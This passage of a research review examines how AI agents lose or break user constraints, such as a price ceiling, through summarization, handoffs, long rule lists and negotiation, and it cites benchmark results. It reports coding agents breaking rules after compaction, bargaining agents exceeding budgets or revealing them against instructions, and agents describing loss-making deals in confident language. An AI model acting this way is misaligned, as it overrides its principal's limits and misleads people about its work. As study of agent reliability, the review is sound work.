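Wang and colleagues' attempts to improve summaries provide some indirect support. Adding an explicit instruction to preserve every lasting constraint raised retention in long chat histories from 1.3% to 24.8% with one model and from 3.3% to 37.6% with another. Yet a small model that only had to read each user message and list any lasting constraints found 90% of them in the same kind of history. So language models can recognize these instructions but lose them when they also have to summarize the work. The small model's task was also easier because it read one message at a time instead of 100,000 tokens at once.

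### Do agents break the rules they have lost?

In Salle and colleagues' tests on ProgramBench, 9 of the 11 GPT-5.4 runs that broke a rule first did so after a summary had dropped that rule. The same was true of 6 of the 10 violating runs with GPT-5.3-Codex. Claude Opus 4.6 had already broken a rule before any compaction in 10 of its 12 violating runs. These figures come from the paper's appendix. In the body, Salle and colleagues write that cheating began before the first compaction, so lost rules could not explain when an agent started to cheat, but the appendix supports this only for Claude Opus 4.6.

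That timing doesn't show that the missing rule caused the violation. Both GPT models' summaries usually lacked most of the rules, so nearly anything the agents did later in a run would have come after a summary with missing rules.

Salle and colleagues therefore compared individual rules in runs that had no violations before the first compaction. Agents broke a rule before the next compaction in 23 of 3,940 cases where the summary had dropped it (0.6%), and in 3 of 1,040 where the summary still stated it (0.3%). In the real coding sessions, agents violated 7 of the 24 dropped constraints that became relevant again (29%), and 26 of 137 preserved ones (19%). In both comparisons, violations were more common when the summary had dropped the rule, as expected, but either difference could be due to chance.

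Wang and colleagues found a much larger effect when they gave the agent an immediate occasion to break the constraint. In one test, an agent with working tools received a request such as emailing a colleague, after an earlier instruction to draft emails but never send them. Using six constraints of this type, the researchers compared what happened with different versions of the history:

| What the agent could see | Answers that respected the constraint |
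|---|---|
| Full history, constraint never given | 27.8% |
| Summary of a history that contained the constraint | 31.8% |
| Full history containing the constraint | 73.4% |
| Summary with the constraint repeated after it | 99.7% |

After compaction, the agent behaved almost as if nobody had given it the constraint. It did better with a short summary and the constraint restated next to it than with the complete history, where the same words were 100,000 tokens back. A short brief that states the limit may therefore be safer than passing on everything the buyer said.

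The two studies probably found different results because the rule mattered more often in one than in the other. A programmer's agent can work for hours without needing the internet, whereas in the email tests the next step was the forbidden one. A price ceiling could resemble either case. If sellers are offering the laptop at $430, the agent can lose the ceiling without consequence, but if they are all asking $490, it needs the ceiling to know not to buy.

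### Why one study finds 17% and another 81%

Wang and colleagues report that 17% of constraints survived compaction on average, compared with 81% in the real coding sessions. They wrote 15 constraints, none of them a price limit, and inserted each one at the start of long histories of chat, tool use and online research. A judge checked whether the summary still contained it.

Much of the gap comes from the methods and models used to do the shortening. The 17% includes two methods that don't use a language model to write a summary. One keeps the last five turns and the other deletes less important words, and both lost almost everything. With the other methods, the open models kept about 9% on average and GPT-5.4-mini, a smaller commercial model, kept about 50%. The real sessions came from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

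Different definitions of a constraint explain less of the gap between the two studies. Wang and colleagues study only "side constraints", which can be removed without changing the task's goal. More than a third of the 269 constraints in the study of real sessions were feature requirements, and most of those would not qualify. Leaving out feature requirements would lower that study's 81% to about 74%.

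The histories also differed. Wang and colleagues joined an average of 128 separate conversations to reach 100,000 tokens of chat, so a summarizer could reasonably have treated an instruction in the first one as out of date. Salle and colleagues counted only constraints that still applied to the current task. With the same prompt, GPT-5.4-mini kept 98% of the constraints in research histories but 6.7% in these chat histories.

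But artificial histories can't be the whole explanation. Wang and colleagues also tested 126 constraints from real programmers' requests for software changes, leaving them in their original histories, and no method kept more than 28.6%. These tests again used the open models, which suggests that the quality of the summarizer matters more than whether the constraint is natural. Scoring may have widened the gap between the two studies a little, since Salle and colleagues accepted a summary that clearly implied a constraint, while Wang and colleagues required it to be stated as an instruction.

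Neither percentage is a good estimate for the laptop handoff, because the assistant has much less to condense. In Wang and colleagues' tool-use histories, retention reached about 90% when the history was 10,000 tokens long, but no open model kept more than 37% at 100,000. Moving the constraint from the first user message to the last also raised retention, from 36% to 80% with one model and prompt. A summary is probably more likely to drop a price ceiling if the buyer names it and then spends an hour comparing screens and keyboards than if the buyer names it just before the handoff.

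### Handoffs between separate agents

In compaction, a model writes for another copy of itself. Handing off to a different agent may not lose much more. In *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, Liu (2026) had agents explore 56 small text-based worlds whose rules they had to discover. In one arrangement, a single agent played eight rounds and kept its full history. In another, eight agents played one round each and passed on a note of at most 300 characters.

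All six models learned less when they had to rely on notes. After eight rounds, the chain of agents had reached the level the single agent reached after about four. But when each new agent received the complete record of the earlier rounds, the chain did as well as the single agent. All the loss therefore came from condensing the record, and none from replacing the agent. This makes it more reasonable to apply the compaction results to handoffs.

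The size of the loss Liu found doesn't apply to price limits. His agents often failed to write down a rule because they had not yet worked it out, whereas the assistant already knows the $480 ceiling from the buyer.

*AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can build agents for business tasks such as checking invoices. In the researchers' own set-up, an orchestrating agent plans the work and a coding agent does it, seeing only the orchestrator's written instructions. In about 10% of builds, the names of the input and output fields, which had to be exact, were lost in this handoff. The problem affected weaker models more and did not affect the strongest.

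A field name is like a price limit in that a rough version of it is useless. But the 10% is only a loose guide to how often an assistant would leave out $480, because the orchestrator was managing a build that could last three hours, and the field names were technical details of the job, not conditions that a person had stressed.

### Do the numbers themselves change?

In most of these studies, the summaries omitted instructions rather than contradicting them. Salle and colleagues found that only 3 of the 269 constraints from real sessions had changed in a way that conflicted with the original.

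Zahn and Chana (2026), in *Facts as First-Class Objects*, tested numbers more directly. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a list of 2,000 invented facts about drugs, mostly measurements such as 47.3 nanomolar, and had it compress the list to about a thirty-seventh of its length. They then asked for 20 of the values. The model gave eight correctly and said it no longer had the other twelve.

That is encouraging, but 20 questions can't rule out an error that occurs one time in 50. The retention rate is also unstable. In another of Zahn and Chana's experiments, the same model kept none of the tested facts, even though the compression was much milder. They use these results to argue for their own system, which stores facts outside the model.

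If a model reports that it has lost a number, the user can supply it again, but an agent in the middle of a task may continue without asking. In a simulated software project, Zahn and Chana included unusual requirements, such as a response time of 73 milliseconds instead of the standard 100, and seven retries instead of three. Once a requirement had disappeared from the summary, the model used the usual value and gave no sign of uncertainty. The laptop has no standard price ceiling, so the second agent might go by the market price instead.

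A number can also stay in a text while its meaning changes. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (Mohamed, Geng et al., 2025), models translated short English texts into another language and back up to 100 times. One news story was about a lorry driver fined after his load destroyed a passing car worth £50,000. With Thai as the other language, the sum had become "up to £50,000" by the second round. By the tenth it was a $50,000 fine imposed on a bus, and by the fiftieth it was $50,000 in compensation paid to the bus.

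The digits lasted through all 100 rounds, but the currency, the payer and the purpose did not. This would be like keeping the $480 in the laptop example but describing it as a target price or as the price without delivery.

The example is extreme. It came from Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, and translation between English and Thai distorted texts much more than translation between English and French. Repeated rephrasing in English also lost facts, so translation was not the only cause. Tighter instructions reduced the damage, as did a lower temperature, which makes a model's choice of words less random.

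A model could well turn $480 into "about $500" or "under $500" when it shortens a text into a summary or brief, but none of these studies measured how often this happens.

### How losses add up over several handoffs

Suppose that the laptop order passes through three handoffs and that a limit has a 90% chance of surviving each one. If the losses are independent, the chance that it survives all three is

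0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729,

or about 73%. A loss rate that looks tolerable for one handoff would then affect more than a quarter of orders. At 99% per handoff, the result after three would be 97%.

Multiplying the shares is valid as long as each one is the share of limits that survive a handoff after surviving all the earlier ones. Assuming that the shares are all equal is more doubtful. Two of the compaction studies allow a rough check of that assumption. The table applies the share of constraints left after the first summary to every later summary and compares the result with what the researchers found.

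| Study | Left after first summary | Later summary | Expected at a constant rate | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zahn and Chana, 20 project requirements | 91% | Third | 75% | 46% |
| Salle and colleagues, three ProgramBench rules | 69% | Tenth | 3% | 36% |

The requirements in Zahn and Chana's project disappeared faster than expected, partly because each round had to compress the original further, from a ninth of its length to a seventeenth and then a thirty-first. A chain of short briefs might not need this increasing compression, but it could still lose limits at an increasing rate. If the first assistant softens "never above $480" to "ideally under $480", the next has less reason to include the limit at all. Later briefs may also contain more instructions, which could make each instruction easier to miss.

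The ProgramBench rules lasted much longer than a constant rate of loss would predict, even though the tenth summaries came mostly from the models that dropped more. A limit that has survived one summary is probably more likely than average to survive another, because it may be prominently worded or the model may be good at copying limits. In the extreme case, an assistant might always copy 90% of its users' limits and miss the same 10%, perhaps because users mention those in passing. Then 90% of limits would survive the first handoff, and all of those would survive the next two. Xu and colleagues found that most losses happened at the first handoff, which fits this pattern better than a steady loss at every step.

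A lost limit can also come back. Some of the coding agents in Wang and colleagues' study restated a constraint while they were working, which put it in the recent history, where the next summary could pick it up. The laptop buyer could do the same by mentioning the $480 again. But if each agent hears only from the one before it, the figure can't be recovered once a brief leaves it out.

Liu's experiment separated the loss from condensing a text once from the loss from condensing an already condensed text. When each writer could consult the record of all earlier rounds, instead of the previous note and a single round, the notes recovered 70–82% of the loss in the worlds where it was largest, without getting longer. For a limit that the buyer has stated in one sentence, the equivalent would be to write each new brief from the buyer's original message instead of the previous agent's version.

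## Is a limit more likely to be missed when it is one of many instructions?

A model can also miss a limit in a short text that nobody has summarized. Suppose the laptop buyer adds four conditions to the $480 ceiling, the requirement to ask before spending more than $450, the ban on refurbished machines and the date of 12 June. The laptop must have a backlit keyboard and a one-year warranty, the seller must accept returns, and the agent must pay by card. The assistant now has to put all eight conditions into the brief, and the second agent has to obey them.

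In instruction-following tests, researchers give a model a simple job, such as writing an essay, along with rules that a program can check, such as a fixed number of paragraphs or a ban on exclamation marks. *When Instructions Multiply* (Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on 216 writing tasks, giving each task with one rule, then with two, and so on up to ten. Because the task stayed the same, any change in the results came from the rules. All ten models, which date from 2024 and early 2025, did worse as the number of rules grew.

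### Two ways to score an answer

These tests usually report two scores:

- single-condition score = conditions met ÷ conditions given, counted over all answers
- complete score = answers that meet every condition ÷ all answers

Let sᵢ be 1 if the answer meets condition i and 0 if it misses it. An answer with n conditions adds (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) ÷ n to the first score and s₁ × s₂ × … × sₙ to the second. One miss lowers the average a little but makes the product zero.

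The complete score is closer to what the laptop buyer needs. An agent that meets seven of the eight conditions but buys a refurbished machine gets 87.5% on the first score, and the buyer still sends the laptop back. The complete score is too strict in one way, because it treats paying by bank transfer as just as bad as paying $510. A buyer who can accept some missed conditions should calculate the complete score for the hard limits alone.

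The share of rules a model obeys can be well above the share of its answers that obey every rule, even when there are very few rules. In *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested 23 reasoning models, all now old, on mathematics problems with one to three rules about the form of the answer. The best model, Qwen3-14B, obeyed 67.1% of the rules but gave a fully compliant answer to only 50.7% of the problems. Of the 23 models, 21 also solved fewer problems when they had rules to follow.

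### The arithmetic of eight conditions

Suppose that a model meets each of the buyer's eight conditions 95% of the time, and that missing one makes it neither more nor less likely to miss another. The chance that it meets all eight is

0.95⁸ ≈ 0.66,

or about 66%. To meet all eight 95% of the time, the model would have to meet each one about 99.4% of the time.

The calculation assumes that misses are independent. In 100 briefs with eight conditions each, a 5% miss rate means 40 misses. If no brief had more than one, they would spoil 40 briefs and leave 60 intact. If they were concentrated eight to a brief, they would spoil only five and leave 95 intact. Independence gives about 66 intact briefs, so the true figure could be much higher than 66%, but not much lower.

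If the assistant includes each of eight conditions in the brief 95% of the time, and the second agent obeys each one it receives 95% of the time, the second agent will obey all eight in about 44% of cases.

### Does a longer list put each limit at greater risk?

The complete score can fall as conditions are added even if the price ceiling is no more likely to be missed. In the calculation above, the ceiling is kept 95% of the time however many other conditions there are. A long list makes the ceiling more likely to be missed only if the single-condition score falls too, and the studies disagree about whether it does.

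Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, tested 15 models on lists of one to 12 rules, choosing from 36 types. One list might ban the letter "e", set the number of paragraphs, limit the length of every word and require the words "solar" and "wind". A program removed combinations that no text could satisfy. Averaged over the models, the single-condition score closely followed

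72.0% × 0.922ᵏ⁻¹,

where k is the number of rules, so each extra rule took away about 8% of what was left. With a single rule the two scores are the same by definition, at about 71%. With eight rules, the models obeyed 41% of the individual rules but only 5.7% of their answers obeyed all eight. Vasileva calls this widening gap a phase transition, although the complete score falls along a smooth curve, losing roughly 31% of its value with each added rule.

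Results varied widely between models. GPT-5.5, the strongest of the 15, obeyed 98% of rules that it received alone, 80% in lists of eight and 53% in lists of 12. Its complete score first dropped below 50% at seven rules, while 12 of the other 14 models dropped below 50% with three rules or fewer.

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *COMPLEXIF*, found no decline in the single-condition score for shorter lists. They built 1,245 conversations of four to ten user messages, introduced one to three rules about form during each, and scored the final answers of 14 models. The complete score fell from 33.4% with one rule to 20.5% with two and 12.5% with three, while the single-condition score stayed between 33.4% and 40.1%. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, obeyed every rule in only 48.4% of conversations.

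Conversation length made no measurable difference. Models followed rules from the first message as often as rules from the last one, so the early rules had not been lost. Xu, Chen and colleagues note that another study, of 50-turn conversations, did find a decline in compliance.

The two results on single rules may be compatible. Vasileva's formula predicts a fall of only 11 points between one rule and three. Xu, Chen and colleagues also kept only conversations for which a strong model satisfied all the rules in at least one of eight attempts. That filter probably removed more of the difficult rules from the longer lists, which would hide a small decline.

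*Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026) tested newer models on easier rules and much longer lists. Every prompt contained the same five rules about the essay's length, paragraphs, first word, closing sentence and punctuation. The other rules named words to include or avoid. The table shows how often three of the models followed every rule.

| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
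| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8% | 75.0% | 23.8% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.9% | 82.5% | 31.2% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0% | 59.4% | 11.9% | 0% |

If Sonnet 5 had followed each rule as reliably in lists of 40 as in lists of ten, it would have obeyed all 40 rules in about 77% of essays instead of 24%. Compliance also collapsed by 80 rules when Eliav counted only the five rules that were in every prompt, so adding rules made models break rules they had followed in shorter lists. This could be partly mechanical, since an essay that has to include dozens of particular words may run over its word limit.

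An agent is more likely to miss a limit in a long list of rules, but how much more likely depends heavily on the rules themselves. A recent model should have little trouble with eight simple conditions but could have a lot with 40.

### Do the misses come together?

Vasileva found little connection between breaking one rule and breaking another. The correlation between pairs of rules averaged 0.067, where 0 means no connection and 1 means that the two always fail together. The connection was strongest between rules that depended on the same feature of the text. For example, an answer with the wrong number of sentences broke every rule that involved counting sentences. The laptop buyer's $450 and $480 are connected in this way, because an agent that forgets to add delivery can misapply both.

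Multiplying the scores for individual rules underestimates how often a model follows all of them, because failures tend to occur together. Even weak links between failures add up over a long list, and a model that refuses to answer or runs out of space breaks most of the rules at once. In Vasileva's tests with six rules, GPT-5.5 followed individual rules 85.8% of the time. If failures were independent, it would have followed all six 40% of the time, but it did so at least half the time. In ComplexIF, models beat the multiplied figure by about three points with two rules and six points with three.

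ComplexIF also has 1,471 tasks with requirements about content and manner, such as keeping a persona or staying within a scope. These requirements are more like the conditions in a brief, and some tasks have about as many of them as the laptop buyer's brief. The table covers tasks with seven to nine requirements, and the independent case is calculated for eight.

| Model | Single requirements met | All met, if misses were independent | All met, as measured |
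|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.6% | 70% | 78% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.3% | 63% | 74% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 93.1% | 56% | 66% |
| Qwen3 32B | 89.1% | 40% | 54% |

The 66% in the worked example is thus somewhat pessimistic, but even Opus 4.6 missed something in more than a fifth of these tasks. The measured figures are less exact than those for rules about form, because AI judges graded most of the requirements. Switching judges moved a model's overall score by up to 8.7 points. Judges can also be far too lenient. When Harada and colleagues had GPT-4o grade answers that were supposed to follow five rules, it passed 82% as fully compliant, while a program that checked the same rules passed 57%.

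Trying again helps less than it would if misses were random. Vasileva let three models answer each prompt five times and counted a success if any answer obeyed every rule. The gain was only about two fifths of what independent attempts would have produced, because the models tended to fail the same prompts each time. With five attempts, or a second pass to correct their own answer, models could handle at most one or two more rules before the complete score dropped below 50%. Telling them to plan first had no consistent effect.

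Letting a model reason at length seems to help more. In Xu, Chen and colleagues' tests, turning on Qwen3.5 27B's reasoning mode raised its complete score from 22.3% to 37.6%, though the model wrote several times as much text.

### Why models can follow thousands of keyword rules

Models do much better on a simpler test. Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025), in *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, asked 20 models to write a business report that included between 10 and 500 given words. The best model of that time included 68% of the words when it was given all 500. Arize, a company that sells monitoring tools for AI agents, reran the test in *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* (2026), and newer models included essentially all 500. GPT-5.5 still included 99% of the words when given up to 5,000, apart from one dip.

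The same GPT-5.5 failed more than half of Vasileva's lists of seven rules. The results differ partly because of the choice of score. Arize reports the percentage of individual words included, so a report that includes 99% of 5,000 words scores well, but it omits 50 words and would fail the complete score, which requires every word.

The other reason is that the rules differ in kind. A required word needs only one place in the report, whereas a rule about length or letters affects every sentence. In Vasileva's tests, models obeyed a rule against using a certain word 98% of the time when it stood alone and 90% on average over all list lengths, while their score for producing the right number of paragraphs fell from 100% to 40%. Scores generally fell most for rules that required the model to keep track of something while it wrote.

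A ceiling on the price of one laptop is more like the forbidden word, since the agent only has to compare each offer with 480. With a budget for 30 laptops from several sellers, the agent has to keep a running total, which is more like keeping to a paragraph count. A long list of instructions would therefore probably make the agent more likely to miss the budget than the ceiling.

### Omission, alteration and position

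Jaroslawicz and colleagues distinguished between leaving out a required word and altering it, for example by writing "accountable" instead of "accountability". With short lists, many of the 2025 models made both errors about equally often. As the lists grew, omissions came to outnumber alterations, and with 500 words on the list, Llama 4 Scout left out about 35 words for every one it altered. Some reasoning models still altered a fair number of words. If the same pattern holds for briefs, an overloaded assistant is more likely to leave out the $480 limit than to change it to $500.

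In two of three studies, a rule's position mattered little in short lists. Jaroslawicz and colleagues compared error rates in the first and last thirds of each list. They found almost no difference in the shortest lists, a preference for early words that peaked in lists of around 150 to 200, and a weaker preference beyond 300. Vasileva shuffled the rules in every prompt and found almost no link between a rule's position and whether it was followed. However, *Deconstructing instruction-following* tested five models with up to 20 constraints and found biases towards both the beginning and the end of the list.

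Eliav compared putting rules in the system prompt with putting the same rules in the user's message. With 160 rules, moving them to the user's message raised Claude Haiku's single-condition score by 6.6 points, lowered Gemini Flash's by 8.7 and made no clear difference to Sonnet 5's. The layout of the list rarely mattered much, but Gemini Flash did far worse when the rules were written as prose or a table. No placement suits every model, but putting the price ceiling first in a brief of eight conditions takes no extra effort.

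### Limits on what an agent may do

Most of these tests concern the wording of a text, but a bargaining agent also has to take actions. *CCTU* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 200 tasks that required tools such as search functions. Each task combined four to 12 kinds of constraint, seven on average, including caps on the number of tool calls, a required order of steps and rules about the final answer. A program checked every step and reported any violation to the model.

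GPT-5.2 completed the most tasks without a violation, at 18.2%. The tasks were difficult, so not all of the other 82% involved a broken limit. Claude Opus 4.6 completed about 15% without a violation, or about 34% counting tasks in which it broke a constraint and then corrected itself. Because a buyer may not be able to undo an overpayment, the lower figure is more relevant to purchases unless software blocks such payments before they go through.

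Two findings are relevant to price limits. Among the limits on resources, models most often broke the cap on total tool calls, which, like a budget, limits a running total. Ye and colleagues suspect that training teaches models to overlook such caps by rewarding them for finishing a task through trial and error. They also found that Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5 sometimes rewrote values given in the prompt when reasoning at length, though they do not say how often. An agent that did this to the maximum price in a purchase form would breach the limit even though its brief was correct.

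### From obeying a limit to passing it on

All of these studies measure whether a model obeys its instructions, not whether it repeats them to another agent. More conditions also mean more chances for error in a brief, since one with eight conditions can go wrong in eight places. When models write briefs, they probably also tend to omit conditions rather than alter them, as they do in summaries.

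The percentages from these tests do not carry over to price limits, because copying "$480 including delivery" is much easier than writing an essay without the letter "e". The most similar rule in the tests is to include certain words, which recent models follow almost perfectly even in lists of hundreds. An assistant explicitly told to include the price limit in the brief would probably do so nearly every time.

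But buyers rarely give that instruction. They tell the assistant what they want, and the assistant has to decide what the second agent needs to know. None of these tests includes that decision, and it may be where most of the losses occur. For example, models were very good at obeying a ban on a word, but exclusions were among the instructions that coding agents most often dropped from their summaries. An assistant that would obey a ban on refurbished laptops when buying one itself might still fail to mention the ban to the agent that does the buying.

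An experiment could test this. Researchers would write conversations in which a buyer states the same ceiling, $480 including delivery, along with zero, one, three, seven, 15 or 31 other conditions, and would vary where the ceiling appears. A model would then brief a second agent without being reminded to include every limit. A program could check each brief for the number and for "including delivery", while people judged whether the brief still presented the ceiling as binding. To show whether obeying a limit differs from passing it on, the same model should also bargain with the same list itself. Telling a 1% loss rate from a 3% one would take nearly 800 briefs for each list length.

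Part of the method was already used to build ComplexIF. To make its conversations sound natural, Xu, Chen and colleagues had a model reword each rule as part of a user's message. They told the model to keep every number in digits, and a program discarded the task if any number or quoted phrase had changed or disappeared. Counting the discarded tasks would give a first estimate of how often a model loses a figure while restating an instruction, even when told to preserve it.

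## Do bargaining agents stay within the price limits they are given?

The second agent may accept $495 even if it receives the $480 ceiling exactly as the buyer stated it. A better brief would not have prevented that, so the rate at which agents break limits they were correctly given is the lowest breach rate that better briefing can achieve.

Several groups of researchers have put a limit directly into an agent's prompt and let it bargain, so their evidence is closer to the laptop purchase than most of the evidence on handoffs.

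### Nine models with a fixed budget

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models bargain over real cars, electronic devices and properties. Each model played both buyer and seller against every model, including itself, for up to 30 rounds. Both agents knew the retail price. The buyer also knew its budget, and the seller knew the wholesale price, which GPT-4o had estimated. In their prompts, the buyer was told not to exceed its budget "under any circumstances", and the seller was told not to sell below the wholesale price.

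The researchers ran the bargaining for 50 products at five budget levels. The table shows those levels for an invented laptop with a $600 retail price and a $400 wholesale price.

| Budget level | Buyer's budget | Prices that respect both limits |
|---|---|---|
| 120% of retail | $720 | $400 to $720 |
| Retail | $600 | $400 to $600 |
| Halfway between wholesale and retail | $500 | $400 to $500 |
| Wholesale | $400 | $400 only |
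| 80% of wholesale | $320 | None |

At the lowest level, the buyer's budget is below the seller's cost, so any deal breaks at least one agent's limit. A price of $410 is over the buyer's budget, $310 is below the seller's cost, and $360 is both. The agents should have ended the negotiation without a deal each time.

Buyers went over budget in 0.36% to 11.76% of negotiations, depending on the model, and sellers sold below cost in 0.31% to 7.91%. The third column is calculated from the second, as explained below.

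| Model | Buyer over budget, all five levels | Buyer over budget, lowest three levels | Seller below cost, all five levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.36% | 0.6% | 1.79% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.53% | 0.9% | 0.87% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.69% | 2.8% | 0.50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.18% | 3.6% | 0.71% |
| o3 | 2.73% | 4.6% | 0.46% |
| o4-mini | 2.98% | 5.0% | 0.31% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 4.78% | 8.0% | 2.14% |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.25% | 10.4% | 5.75% |
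| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.76% | 19.6% | 7.91% |

No buyer broke its budget at the retail level or above. This is limited evidence that buyers keep to their budgets, because a buyer with $600 or $720 for the laptop could only have gone over by paying more than the list price. All the breaches came from the other three levels, which made up three fifths of the negotiations, so the average breach rate there was five thirds of the overall rate. This higher rate is the relevant one for a buyer whose ceiling is below the asking price.

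In their text, Zhu and colleagues put both GPT-3.5 and Qwen2.5-7B at over 10% of all cases, but their results table gives 6.25% for GPT-3.5. The text's figure for GPT-3.5 may cover only the three tighter budgets, which would fit a rate of about 10%.

Some of the low breach rates could partly be due to misreadings by GPT-4o, which judged from the buyer's last message whether the buyer had accepted and took the price from the seller's message. If a buyer with a $500 limit offered to take a laptop at $500, and GPT-4o read this as agreement to the seller's $520, it would have recorded a breach that never happened. The study also missed breaches caused by accessories, insurance and warranties, because the researchers told GPT-4o to ignore their price. A buyer with a $500 limit that agreed to $495 plus $30 for a charger would have been recorded as staying within it. The study therefore can't show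 how well agents apply a limit such as "$480 including delivery", which covers more than the price of the product.

Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025) describes an agent that exceeded its buyer's budget. The buyer had $500 for an iPhone that normally cost $1,000, and the agent agreed to pay $900. The prompt had told the agent to pursue a discount, and it got one, but it also committed the buyer to spending $400 over budget. Jiaxin Pei, one of the researchers, told Stanford HAI that he would not trust an AI to negotiate his next car purchase.

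### Poor bargaining within the budget

Zhu and colleagues also found three ways in which agents served their principals badly without breaking a limit. In one, some buyers with the largest budget paid more than the retail price. This often happened after the seller asked early on how much the buyer could spend. Many buyers answered, although their prompts told them not to reveal the budget unless necessary, and the sellers then quoted prices close to that figure. The DeepSeek models, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini never overpaid in this way, but the other four models did.

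Some negotiations never reached a decision. The buyer agent kept asking for a lower price after the seller had stated its minimum, until the 30 rounds ran out. Weaker models with low budgets did this most often, especially Qwen2.5-7B. An agent that did this when buying the laptop would not overspend, but whoever it was buying for might hear nothing until it was too late to get a machine by 12 June.

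Buyers also bargained less hard when they had more to spend. The average discount fell as the budget rose, with a gap of nearly nine percentage points between the budget levels with the largest and smallest discounts. Part of that gap may be arithmetic, since a buyer with $400 for a $600 laptop needs a discount of at least a third to stay within budget, while a buyer with $720 needs none. But the researchers also saw buyers with budgets at or above retail accept the seller's price as soon as it fell below their budget, even though they were prompted to get the lowest price possible.

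So an agent can treat a maximum as a target even when the brief labels it correctly. The prompts contained no target price like the laptop buyer's $420, so the experiment doesn't show whether a target price would have kept the buyers bargaining.

### Do newer models break their limits less often?

All nine of those models are now old. *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, May 2026) describes TERMS-Bench, which covers 12 more recent models and GPT-4o-mini. Each agent took part in 1,800 negotiations, as buyer or seller, each over a single price and lasting up to ten rounds. The opponent was a program with fixed rules and a secret reservation price. A language model put the program's moves into words but had no influence on them.

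In 600 of the 1,800 negotiations, no price suited both sides. The program never offered or accepted a price worse than its own limit, so any deal in these cases meant that the agent being tested had broken its limit. Twelve of the 13 models made no such deals, and Qwen3.6-Plus made one in 600 cases (0.17%). A model with no such deals in 600 attempts could still have a true rate of up to about 0.5%.

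That measure misses smaller breaches, however. If the laptop buyer's ceiling is $480 and the seller won't go below $500, an agent that offers $490 has exceeded its authority, but the breach isn't counted because the seller refuses. In a real market, another seller might have accepted. Zhang and colleagues also recorded "critical violations", which include any offer or acceptance beyond the agent's own limit, whether or not a deal follows, as well as prices outside the permitted range and invalid moves. Seven models had none. The highest rates were 2.06% for Qwen3.6-Plus, 1.50% for Grok 4.20 and 1.33% for GLM-5.1.

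Agents that bargained well sometimes broke their price limits. GLM-5.1 captured 72% of the available surplus in the deals it closed, more than any other model, but it was also among the three with the most violations. Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro captured only 52% but had violations in just 0.06% of negotiations. GPT-4o-mini had no violations, but it closed barely half of the possible deals. Claude Opus 4.6 captured 70% of the surplus with no violations.

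The older study has a similar pattern. OpenAI's o3 was the strongest bargainer of the nine models, but it went over budget more than seven times as often as GPT-4o-mini. Zhu and colleagues report that stronger bargainers had fewer problems overall (a correlation of −0.67), but their index of problems combines breaches with overpayment and endless bargaining. A buyer choosing an agent therefore needs to check its breach rate as well as the prices it gets.

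An agent can also avoid a bad deal by luck, because the seller ends the talks first or the rounds run out. Zhang and colleagues counted how often each agent recognized that no deal was possible and ended the talks itself, and found that the rate varied considerably between models. An agent that relies on the seller to leave may do worse against a patient seller.

Several features of TERMS-Bench probably helped the agents. Each had to enter its price in a separate field, apart from its message, and models with adjustable reasoning ran at the highest setting. A shopping service might choose a cheaper setting. The program also bargained only over price. It could bargain hard, and one version sent messages designed to apply pressure, but it never offered an extra warranty for another $15. The researchers repeated the test on 11 of the models with price histories of real Amazon products, and this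 time none of them made a deal when no deal was possible.

### Limits that the agent has to calculate

A principal may set a limit without giving a number. For example, a shop that buys stock may tell its agent not to make a loss, and the agent then has to work out which prices would cause one. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, tested this kind of limit with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A buyer and a seller negotiated how many units the buyer would order and what it would pay for the whole order. The seller's cost was $30 a unit, and the buyer could resell each unit for $60 but did not know exactly how many customers would come. Both were told to reject any contract on which they would lose money. If they did not reach a deal within ten rounds, both made zero profit.

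In the main experiment, each model bargained against a copy of itself. The flagship models never signed a contract on which either side could expect a loss. The mid-tier models signed one in 0.6% of cases, and the oldest tier did in 19.2%. Within the oldest tier, the rate was 2.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 20.0% for Qwen2.5-14B and 36.2% for GPT-4o-mini.

In 79% of the loss-making contracts, the buyer agreed to pay more than it could expect to earn. A worked example shows how easily that can happen. Suppose a buyer expects demand of about 80 units, with a standard deviation of 10, and orders 80. Multiplying 80 by $60 gives $4,800. But if only 70 customers come, ten units stay unsold, and if 90 come, the buyer has only 80 to sell. With normally distributed demand, the average number sold is

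80 − 10 × 0.399 ≈ 76,

and the expected revenue is about $4,560. A payment of $4,700 looks like a profit of $100 but is an expected loss of about $140. In the other 21% of loss-making contracts, the seller accepted less than its production cost, although it only had to multiply the number of units by $30 to check.

Liang and Xu noticed that agents used confident strategic language when they made either kind of error, so a principal reading the agent's own account of the deal would have had no warning. They can't say whether an agent miscalculated, forgot to check or ignored the instruction. They also note that GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B were the only models that did not reason at length before answering, but these were also the oldest, so either fact could explain the results.

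The flagship models had a clean record except when they faced models from other companies, where three of 1,440 negotiations ended in a contract that lost money for one side. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max was the seller in all three.

All three studies tested GPT-4o-mini, whose results suggest that calculating a limit is much harder than obeying one. The third row comes from an extension of TERMS-Bench in which the outcome of each negotiation depends on the costs of a small trading business.

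| Study | What GPT-4o-mini had to check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Price against a stated budget | Over budget in 0.36% of negotiations |
| Zhang and colleagues, main test | Price against a stated limit | No violations |
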